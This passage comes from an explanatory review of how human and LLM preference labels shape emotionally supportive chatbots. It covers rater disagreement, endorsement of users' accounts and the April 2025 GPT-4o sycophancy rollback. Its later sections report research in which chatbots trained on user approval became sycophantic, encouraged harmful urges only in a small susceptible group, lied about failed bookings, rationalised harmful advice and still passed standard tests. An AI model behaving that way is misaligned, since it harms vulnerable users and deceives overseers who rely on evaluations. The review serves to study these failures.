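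A more serious problem is that crowd workers sometimes read a reply in the opposite way from the experts. In one conversation, the supporter said, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Of four crowd workers, one called it dismissive, and the other three called it validating, encouraging or understanding. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way, although there were only three of them and up to eleven crowd workers per conversation. A preference pair based on such a misreading would reward the dismissive reply.

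### Where LLM judges match the experts

The median kappa between Gemini and the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' own median of 0.58. The comparison favours Gemini because it was compared with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. Gemini's instructions also included a guide to good empathic communication and three examples that the experts had scored. The crowd workers had no such help from these experts, so the results don't show that a language model understands empathy better than a layperson.

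Gemini agreed least with the experts on whether a reply dismissed emotions, with a kappa of 0.17, compared with 0.49 among the experts themselves. In a further comparison of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet using two styles of prompt, none scored above 0.14 on this question. A chatbot trained on rewards from these judges could therefore learn to ask good questions but still dismiss users' emotions.

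### Clinicians and difficult conversations

For its October 2025 report, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious situations, including psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The clinicians' agreement rate of 71% to 77% includes agreement by chance, which kappa corrects for. If two clinicians agree 74% of the time and each calls half the replies desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If each calls 80% desirable, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa is 0.19. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but doesn't give the proportions needed to calculate kappa.

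The two therapists who checked PsyCoPref agreed more often, on 87% of pairs, but that dataset already excluded pairs with closely matched replies. OpenAI's clinicians, by contrast, judged conversations that the company had chosen because they were difficult.

The clinicians' overall findings are still useful even though they disagreed about single replies. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, based on 507 to 677 ratings in each area. Random differences between raters largely average out over that many replies. These differences are a bigger problem for training, because each label determines which behaviour to reinforce in one situation, and a second clinician would often have given the opposite label.

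### Judging for somebody else

In all these studies, raters judged replies meant for another person. Zhang and colleagues tried to make this easier in a small pilot for EMPA by having annotators study a description of a persona until they could answer as that person. The annotators then rated each reply in the first person, asking whether they would feel understood and supported.

The annotators still disagreed substantially, though the paper gives no figure. They struggled with personas whose lives they knew little about, such as elite climbers and people with rare diseases, and with extreme outlooks such as profound self-loathing. In those cases they fell back on stereotypes. Their own values and mood on the day also affected their ratings, so even one annotator's standards drifted.

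One of EMPA's personas has left her job to prepare for the entrance exam for a master's degree in journalism, and she fears that people will dismiss her commitment by telling her it's fine if she doesn't get in. Another exhausted student might be relieved to hear the same sentence. An annotator who would like to hear it too could easily give it a high score, even though this persona fears hearing it.

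Zhang and colleagues also tested how EMPA's own scores change with the persona. They kept 251 replies word for word but reversed the priority of some of the persona's needs. EMPA's score, which is based on an LLM judge's ratings, fell for 72.5% of the replies. The average drop was 1.22 from a starting average of 2.61, but the median drop was only 0.17, so a minority of scores fell sharply while most hardly changed. The judge was told the new priorities, so this shows that the score follows the persona description. Real people with those needs might react differently.

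### Real disagreement and missing labels

Raters can appear to disagree when they don't. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) shows this with emotion labels for 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Three research assistants could give each passage up to three emotions, but one assistant labelled only 184 passages.

If blanks count as answers, that annotator's agreement with the other two is about 0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical labels. On the 184 passages alone, it is 0.39 with one and 0.38 with the other. These higher figures may overstate agreement, because the third annotator seems to have picked passages that were easier to agree about. The two diligent annotators also agreed more on those 184 passages (0.49) than they did overall (0.38).

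Some of the remaining disagreement comes from overlapping categories. The two diligent annotators chose the same first emotion for 42% of passages but had at least one emotion in common for 62%. When one chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual. A hostile passage can express both emotions, so both annotators may be right.

Preference data can hide the same differences, though these annotators worked with novels and weren't judging replies in support conversations. A pair may have no winner because the rater skipped it, found both replies equally good, or thought both were harmful. If raters must choose, some will guess, and their guesses will look like differences in taste. Raters for GoEmotions, a large emotion dataset, could mark a text as very unclear. Öhman and colleagues found that raters with at least 100 annotations used this option between 0% and 12.6% of the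 time.

### What happens when two groups share one score

Suppose every rater is careful and no labels are missing, but people want different things. Many people in the position of the seeker whose sister stopped speaking to them after the funeral are choosing between a comforting reply and one that gives advice. Each person in 60% of this group prefers the comforting reply with probability 0.9, and each person in the other 40% prefers it with probability 0.2.

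A dataset that pools their choices contains this preference for comfort:

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

The Bradley-Terry model turns that into a gap between the two replies' scores:

$$\log\frac{0.62}{0.38} = 0.49.$$

The gap would be 2.20 for the first group and −1.39 for the second if each were calculated separately. The pooled reward model estimates a gap of 0.49, a mild preference for comfort that neither group has. More labels would only make that estimate more precise.

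Training can then turn this mild preference into a nearly fixed rule. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, and beta is 0.1. The chatbot that maximizes the reinforcement learning objective is $\exp(0.49/0.1)$, or about 134, times as likely to give comfort as advice. It gives comfort more than 99% of the time, even though raters chose advice 38% of the time.

The next table shows how often different chatbots would give people the reply they prefer.

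| What the chatbot does | First group | Second group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives comfort | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| Gives comfort 62% of the time, at random | 60% | 43% | 53% |
| Gives comfort to the first group and advice to the second | 90% | 80% | 86% |

A chatbot that has no information about the user does best by always giving comfort. Choosing between the two replies at random helps the second group but makes the overall result worse. To get from 62% to 86%, the chatbot needs information about which group the user is in.

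### Would expert labels help?

Expert labels can fix mistakes, such as the crowd workers' misreading of a dismissive reply, but not the problem in this example, because an expert who sees only the seeker's message doesn't know which group the seeker belongs to. If every expert chose comfort, the score gap would grow and the second group would still get the wrong reply four times out of five.

In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) chose two people without medical training to judge whether patients' online questions called for empathy. They argue that lay raters are better suited to this because they share the point of view of the patient who will receive the reply. They cite research in which clinicians missed openings for empathy while focusing on the diagnosis, and in which doctors' ratings of their own empathy didn't match their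 patients' ratings.

Kumar and colleagues also have some evidence against treating expert ratings as the truth. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had shared their troubles rated how the replies made them feel. Across six questions, the crowd's median kappa with these people was 0.33, while the experts' was 0.11.

But this may only reflect how generously each group scores. The support seekers mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and crowd workers are generous too, so the two groups could give similar scores without agreeing about which replies were better. Experts who gave every reply a lower score would have a lower kappa even if they ranked the replies exactly as the seekers did. Having all three groups compare the same pairs of replies would remove the effect of generosity.

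The lay raters in Randhawa and colleagues' study also disagreed with each other. Across 1,296 questions, their kappa was 0.52 on whether a warm or concerned reaction was called for, and 0.40 on whether the reply should show understanding of the patient's feelings or experiences. When one patient asked about pain and her menstrual cycle, the female rater saw distressing uncertainty in the question, while the male rater considered it factual.

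Both raters also missed some serious illness. In 100 cases, GPT-4o flagged symptoms as serious enough to call for an emotional reaction when neither rater had. The first author reviewed 25 of these and agreed with GPT-4o in 40%, including a patient with complications after a liver transplant. Another 16% were borderline. In the other 44%, GPT-4o had overrated vivid but less serious complaints, such as a numb lip after dental work.

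Clinicians are better placed to judge whether a reply misses a dangerous symptom, while the person who receives it knows best whether it was comforting. A layperson rating a reply meant for someone else has neither advantage, though they may resemble the recipient more than a clinician does. Most crowd-labelled preference data comes from such raters.

### Keeping each rater's labels

Some researchers treat unusual labels as noise. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used essays people wrote after reading distressing news stories. The writers also rated how sympathetic, moved or tender they felt. When an LLM's score for an essay differed from the writer's by more than a set amount, the researchers replaced the writer's score with the LLM's.

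A smaller model trained on the altered scores predicted the writers' original scores better, with a correlation of up to 0.648, so some of the replaced scores were probably given carelessly. But the same rule also replaces accurate scores from people who felt something unusual. In the comfort and advice example, if the LLM judge favoured comfort, the rule would label much of the second group as mistaken.

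Öhman and colleagues recommend keeping every annotator's original labels under an anonymous identifier, along with a record of which answers are missing. This lets developers compute a majority vote without losing the individual labels.

The identifiers help show whether a pooled preference of 62% comes from the two groups in our example or from a population in which everyone chooses comfort 62% of the time. In both cases, two randomly chosen people agree only 53% of the time, which looks like noise. Asking each person about two similar pairs distinguishes the cases, because people give the same answer both times in 76% of cases with two groups but only 53% in the uniform population. Personalising the chatbot would help a great deal with two groups but not at all in the uniform population.

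A majority vote hides this and also exaggerates the preference. With three randomly chosen raters per pair, comfort would win 68% of the majority votes, compared with 62% of individual votes, and with more raters its share would approach 100%. Three-person majorities like those of Huang and colleagues make sense if the minority vote is a mistake, but not if it reflects a different need.

### Training for the individual

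Personalised preference training lets the score depend on the user as well as the reply. With $u$ for what the chatbot knows about the user, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x,u) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,u) - r(x,y_l,u)\big).$$

The two groups can now have their separate gaps of 2.20 and −1.39. The difficulty moves to $u$, because a distressed person rarely opens with a description of how they like to be supported. If the chatbot guesses the group correctly with probability $q$, whichever group the person is in, it gives them the reply they prefer with probability

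$$0.86q + 0.14(1-q) = 0.14 + 0.72q.$$

This exceeds the 62% from always giving comfort only if $q$ is above two thirds. A chatbot that guesses right 60% of the time would do worse than one that doesn't personalise. A chatbot could also ask whether the person would like some ideas or just wants someone to listen, as recommended in the guide that Kumar and colleagues gave their LLM judges.

Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on ESConv, with 500 general instructions mixed in. The model then replied to conversations from ExTES and ServeForEmo. After each reply, it guessed the user's profile, emotion, personality and intention, criticised its own reply, and rewrote it to suit that person. The first reply became the rejected one in a preference pair, and the revised reply became the chosen one.

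Two rounds of DPO on such pairs, with an added SFT term, taught the model to give the revised kind of reply directly. Revision tended to lengthen replies, so when a revised reply was more than twice as long as the original, Ye and colleagues used the reply from the dataset instead.

GPT-4o scored replies to 100 conversations from ESConv on a five-point scale:

| Measure | After SFT | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
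|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.08 | 3.42 | 3.56 |
| Empathy | 2.56 | 3.32 | 3.42 |
| Helpfulness | 2.72 | 3.16 | 3.22 |
| Coherence | 4.28 | 4.84 | 4.54 |
| Overall | 2.62 | 3.08 | 3.22 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. People also preferred the later versions. Fifty undergraduates chatted with the models and rated them, and four graduate students chose at every turn which of two replies to continue with. These students judged replies to their own messages, which avoids the difficulty that EMPA's annotators had.

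The results show that this training improved on SFT, but they are weak evidence for personalisation. Ye and colleagues didn't check whether the model's guesses about users were right, or whether a reply written for one user suited that user better than it suited others. A revised reply could have won because it was more specific or less formulaic, which most people would like. They also reported only average ratings and didn't calculate agreement between raters, which they considered impractical with so many participants. An average can rise even if the chatbot gets worse for a minority of users, which personalisation is supposed to prevent.

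One of their printed conversations shows how the training can fall short. A student says research is painful and lonely and they want to drop out. After two rounds of DPO, the model replies that "quitting isn't an option yet" and that hard times will help them grow. It doesn't ask what has made the work so lonely, or whether the student wants encouragement to stay or help with leaving.

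## What do raters miss in a reply they like?

Preference labels show disagreement between raters, but they can't record what raters don't notice in a reply. Raters often overlook endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of who or what is to blame. It is easy to confuse with accepting the user's feelings as understandable, because both sound warm.

Suppose the person whose sister stopped speaking to them had written that she was punishing them. A chatbot that replies "That silence must hurt" accepts the feeling, but one that replies "She's punishing you" states a guess about the sister's motives as fact after hearing only one side.

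### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) worked with a clinical psychologist to list nine things a supportive reply can do. They then sorted the nine into three groups using factor analysis, which finds measures that tend to rise and fall together. Each example below comes from their scoring guide.

- **Soothing** means accepting the person's feelings, calming them or affirming their worth: "Given how that unfolded, it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated."
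- **Reframing** means offering another interpretation, explaining a psychological pattern or disputing the user's view of who is at fault: "sometimes people react defensively when they're stressed".
- **Endorsement** means treating the user's interpretation as fact, agreeing with their moral judgement or raising the emotional intensity: "They clearly don't respect you."

How soothing a reply was had almost no correlation (0.04) with whether it endorsed the user's account.

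These groups don't separate good replies from bad ones. If a user blames themselves, "You didn't do anything wrong here" counts as reframing, even when the chatbot can't know whether it's true. Chi and colleagues told their judges to record what a reply did, whether or not it suited the situation.

GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the replies to 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from venting forums and half from advice forums. It answered each post three times, once with no added instruction, once as a close friend of the writer, and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, noted whether each of the nine behaviours was present and rated its strength from 1 to 4. Both judges produced usable scores for 8,930 replies. Each of the soothing behaviours appeared in 80% to 93% of replies, and each of the endorsing ones in 19% to 40%.

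### The friend and the therapist

The table shows how far each persona moved the scores from those of the default replies. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores normally spread.

| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both personas were more soothing than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the reverse. These shifts were modest, though they came from only two short sentences of instruction. The friend stated the user's interpretation as fact more often than the therapist did, by 13 percentage points, and agreed with the user's moral judgement more often, by 7 points. The two personas did not reliably differ in how often they raised emotional intensity, so a reader couldn't spot the friend's extra endorsement by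 looking for heated language.

Reply length doesn't explain the difference in endorsement between friend and therapist, which grew from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations after Chi and colleagues adjusted for length. The same adjustment shrank the gap in reframing from about 0.30 to 0.17 and removed the small difference in soothing.

The chatbot endorsed venting posts more than requests for advice, and the gap between friend and therapist was wider for venting posts. Chi and colleagues compared posts by people who had used both kinds of forum and found much more all-or-nothing language in the venting posts. The chatbot therefore tended to agree most when the user's account was likely to be most one-sided.

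### What lay raters noticed

Chi and colleagues then chose 30 of the posts, with their 90 replies, for people to judge. They recruited 94 adults in the United States, each of whom read one post and its three replies without knowing that an AI had written the replies. These lay raters answered a simplified version of the nine questions and scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and desirability. Two annotators from a university counselling programme separately coded 60 of the replies using the full guide.

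Both experts marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 cases, with up to three cases per reply. The majority of lay raters caught 18 of them (60%). When both experts marked such a behaviour as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time, so lay raters were more likely to miss endorsement than to report it when it was absent. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. Lay majorities caught 67% of reframing, so this result alone doesn't show that endorsement is harder to notice.

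The agreement between individual lay raters gives a clearer difference. On a scale where 1 means that scores depend only on the reply and 0 means that they don't depend on it at all, their reliability was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement. Averaging over more raters helps, according to a standard formula in which $r$ is the reliability of one rater and $n$ is the number of raters:

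$$\text{reliability of the average} = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

With three raters per reply, reliability would be 0.55 for soothing but only 0.21 for endorsement. Reaching 0.7 would take about 6 raters for soothing and 27 for endorsement. Few preference datasets have close to 27 labels per reply.

The experts found endorsement difficult too. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsement. The scoring guide may be part of the reason. Its lowest strength for stating the user's interpretation as fact is "No endorsement", and a sample answer for the LLM judges marks the behaviour as present in a reply that only repeats the user's view as the user's view. A clearer definition might have helped the experts, and perhaps the lay raters, agree more often.

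The LLM judges' scores for endorsement agreed fairly well with the two experts' average score, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. This makes the judges useful for checking large numbers of replies, but it doesn't make them better than the experts, because an average is steadier than either expert's scores alone. The judges may still miss other faults. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, LLM judges were poor at recognising when a reply dismissed someone's emotions.

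Raters gave the personas similar overall ratings, with average helpfulness of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. They had noticed some differences in style, since they guessed the persona correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The friend scored 2.93 on desirability and the therapist 2.67, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, lay raters slightly prefer the persona that endorses more. The personas also differed in other ways, so raters could have disliked the endorsement but liked the friend's style enough to offset it. A direct test would use pairs of replies that differ only in whether they endorse the user's account.

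### How a near-tie affects training

Chi and colleagues did not train a model, so what follows about preference training is inference. If raters choose endorsing and non-endorsing replies equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, and optimisation favours neither. In theory, the chatbot then keeps the reference model's mix of the two. In practice, training for something raters do reward, such as a friendly tone, can also change how often the chatbot gives endorsing replies, and the ratings would not reveal the change.

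As in the example of comfort and advice, training can magnify even a slight preference. Suppose raters choose the endorsing reply 52% of the time. The gap between the two scores is then

$$\log\frac{0.52}{0.48} = 0.08.$$

If raters prefer the endorsing reply 52% of the time, the reward difference is about 0.08. With a beta of 0.1, the chatbot that maximizes the reinforcement learning objective multiplies the reference model's odds of endorsing by $\exp(0.08/0.1)$, or about 2.2. If the reference model endorsed half the time, the trained chatbot would do so 69% of the time. But developers would need about 4,900 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52% preference from an even split, and many of the human-labelled datasets in this field contain fewer.

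Developers could instead give endorsement its own score, as the psychotherapy project with several training goals did for safety. Chi and colleagues suggest controlling endorsement separately from soothing, either in training or by checking replies before the user sees them.

However, a chatbot should sometimes endorse a user's view. Someone whose partner hits them should hear that this is wrong, and a chatbot that declined to take a view would be cold and possibly dangerous. Chi and colleagues also note that tentative agreement can build rapport. Endorsement becomes a problem when a reply treats an uncertain interpretation as settled. A penalty on all endorsement could teach the chatbot to doubt everyone who reports mistreatment, much as training against confrontation made a counselling chatbot less persistent.

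### Bystanders and recipients

These lay raters were all bystanders judging replies to somebody else. The recipient might be even less likely to notice endorsement, because a reply that states their own belief as fact will seem accurate to them. Chi and colleagues didn't test this, but other studies show how bystanders and recipients react to AI replies in general.

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which a total of 556 bystanders read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis line. The AI replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, and the crisis responders' replies averaged 3.47. The AI's lead was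 larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

The fourth experiment tested possible reasons. Participants rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were, and the AI scored higher on all three. But the validation measure covered agreeing with the person and making judgements, as well as accepting their feelings. A reply could therefore score higher by endorsing the person's account, and the result doesn't show how much of the AI's lead came from this.

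Ovsyannikova and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for recipients. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. In its last study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should reply to each. They chose a human 58% of the time. About eight hours later, the researchers began sending each person replies to up to two of their situations, one from a human and one from an AI if they had chosen both. Every reply was accurately labelled as human or AI.

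The recipients rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher than the human replies on a seven-point scale, for empathy and for making them feel heard. But people received AI replies only for situations where they had chosen an AI, and they may have chosen it where they expected it to do well. In addition, the human replies came from paid strangers, who are easier to outdo than a friend.

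The AI's lead over human writers depends heavily on who those writers are. In two earlier studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in situations that the researchers supplied, and research assistants wrote the human replies. The AI led by more than 0.8 points. The lead fell to about 0.2 when the human replies came from people selected for their empathy or trained for crisis work. A dataset that pairs AI replies with hurried human ones would therefore train a reward model mainly to recognise careful writing.

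So recipients and bystanders both tend to rate AI replies highly, but they might still choose different replies from a pair written by one chatbot, which is the comparison that matters for preference training. Neither study had both groups rate the same replies. Kumar and colleagues did compare the two groups, and lay bystanders' scores agreed only weakly with recipients' scores.

Judging one reply at a time also hides repetition, as it did with the counselling chatbot that came to open most of its replies with "Okay". In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues compared how 3,265 replies by six language models and 1,290 by people used ten tactics, such as validating feelings and paraphrasing. The models' replies tended to follow a common template.

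### Knowing that an AI wrote the reply

Raters' opinions also depend on who they think wrote the reply. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received an AI-written reply, which the researchers labeled as human or AI. They rated the replies labeled as human as more empathic and supportive, and had more positive and fewer negative feelings after reading them.

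*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) tested 272 people and found a difference in empathy ratings of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The effect therefore also appeared with a newer model, although the replication was a small student project.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an account of the research from a co-author's institute, the label made almost no difference to replies that emphasised understanding the person's feelings, but it mattered for replies that emphasised sharing those feelings or caring about the person. People seem more willing to believe that an AI understands them than that it shares their feelings or cares.

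Evidence on how authorship labels affect bystanders' ratings is mixed. In the comparison with crisis responders by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, accurate labels cut the AI's lead in compassion from 0.83 points to 0.38. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found that labels mattered less. They had participants rate advice written by GPT-4 or by people to a friend facing a possible breakup, with labels that were sometimes false.

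In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, with 641 people in the final sample, the label had no significant effect. But nearly a third of the original participants had failed a question about their instructions, so the label may not have been prominent enough. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the label appeared on every page. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. The actual author made about twice as much difference, with advice written by GPT-4 averaging 4.05 and advice written by people averaging 3.46. The researchers had picked texts that earlier readers considered especially human, which may have weakened the label's effect.

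Rubin and colleagues found that the AI label lowers some replies' scores more than others. This matters for preference training because an uneven penalty can change which of two replies is preferred, whereas an equal one would cancel out. For example, raters who believe a person wrote both replies might choose the one that dwells on how deeply the writer shares the user's pain, while users who know they are talking to a chatbot might prefer the one that shows a precise understanding of the problem.

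Hiding the source from raters prevents prejudice against AI, but in this case it would train the chatbot to claim feelings that its users don't believe it has. None of these studies tested how hiding the source affects preference pairs. Still, if the finished chatbot will identify itself as an AI, raters should probably know that an AI wrote the replies they compare.

### How much emotion suits the situation

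A rater's preference in one situation may not carry over to another. Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, showed 51 people 12 situations, each with a non-emotional, a moderately emotional and a deeply emotional reply. The replies were similar in length and amount of advice, which helps separate emotional tone from other things raters reward.

People more often chose deeply emotional replies to news of a promotion, a dream job or a new home. They leaned towards moderately emotional replies to regret over past mistakes, and relatively more towards moderate or non-emotional ones after a breakup. Preferences varied across the 12 situations more than chance would easily explain, but no two situations differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The study therefore doesn't establish which tone suits a particular situation,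 such as a breakup.

Average satisfaction scores hid this variation. They were almost the same for moderate replies (7.98) and deep ones (7.96), and much lower for non-emotional replies (4.96). But scores for deep replies varied much more, with a standard deviation of 2.18 against 1.32 for moderate replies, so some people disliked them. After seeing the examples, 14 people moved towards a more emotional style than they had first favoured, while 9 went from deep to moderate, often because deep replies could feel exaggerated or artificial.

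A reward model can learn preferences that vary with the situation more easily than those that vary between people, because its score already depends on the user's message. It can learn that news of a promotion calls for more enthusiasm than an admission of regret without inferring what kind of person is writing, but it needs training pairs from both situations. If most pairs come from one kind of conversation, the chatbot may learn the tone that suits those conversations and use it everywhere.

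## Do replies that users approve of leave them better off?

Unlike most of the raters described so far, users judge replies to their own messages. A company can also collect their clicks at almost no cost, so their approval is an attractive training signal. But users give it within moments of reading a reply, and a supportive reply should help them for longer than that.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

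On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see there was a problem, and it changed the chatbot's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In Meta's live test, a reward for heart reactions similarly reduced helpfulness.

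The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data, so it is hard to tell how much the thumbs-up clicks contributed to the episode. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

Before the release, OpenAI's prepared tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the new version. The user trial relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, which measure much the same approval that the new reward encouraged, so it couldn't reveal problems with relying on approval.

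In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's personality or behaviour, even when users like the new version.

### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

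Researchers suspected that human feedback encourages sycophancy before this update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of general chat comparisons. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from those features.

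Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people chose, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies with the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. Consistent with this, Ibrahim and colleagues later found that supervised fine-tuning for warmth can by itself increase sycophancy.

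Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an LLM judge assess whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The table shows how often the chosen reply agreed more than the rejected one and how often it agreed less. The last column gives the difference between those two figures for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

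| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen reply agreed more | Chosen reply agreed less | Difference | Difference for invalid moral or relationship claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers, as if the request were theirs | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

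In all three datasets, the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. These results weaken the case for the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people reward it.

But the +23.4 figure is worrying for supportive chatbots. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users comparing answers to their own messages, and someone in the middle of a quarrel might make just this kind of unfounded claim about morals or relationships to a chatbot. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the voters' personal stake may not explain the figure.

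An LLM judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness instructions rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views and penalised those that challenged the user. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using judges that either emphasised a value or favoured its opposite.

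Emphasising supportiveness made inappropriate agreement about 6 percentage points more common than emphasising its opposite. Across 20 values, the rate averaged 39.9% when the value was emphasised and 36.9% when its opposite was. The researchers picked those values because they seemed likely to have this effect. When they tested 20 random values, emphasising some increased inappropriate agreement and emphasising others reduced it. So the danger comes mainly from how the instructions define support. A definition that rewards accepting feelings, but not agreeing about the facts, might avoid it.

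Removing openly sycophantic replies from the preference data may not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that DPO can make a model more sycophantic even when the preference pairs, if anything, favour disagreement. When just one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Whether the sycophancy carried over depended on which two models wrote the chosen and rejected replies, so the signal may be spread over many pairs that each look harmless.

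### Two users in a hundred

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on little except the approval of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and a language model supplied the users' feedback. The researchers then used KTO to train the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback.

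In the therapy-like setting, simulated users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone. At first, every user approved of replies that supported the urge. Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned to encourage users to act on their urges, and it gave them advice on how to do it.

Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of their simulated users susceptible. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and still behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

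A simplified example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose susceptible users give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for good advice, and everyone else does the reverse.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 1.00 |

Targeting gets the most approval however small the group is, provided the chatbot can recognise its members. A company comparing the last two chatbots by average approval would find that the harmful one scored slightly higher, and might release it.

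Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed general safety examples into every round. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour hardly decreased, but the chatbot did better on standard safety tests.
- **Filtering.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but the therapy chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In a separate task about booking tickets, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

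When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Reading the chatbot's reasoning could also mislead a developer. A therapy chatbot made to write out its reasoning before replying almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Nobody knows how many real users would reward a chatbot in this way, and the experiment couldn't measure this because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. But it does show that a developer can't rely on sensible feedback from most users to protect the rest. The finding matters most for supportive chatbots, whose users often reveal in their first message how vulnerable they are.

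### Hearing that you were right

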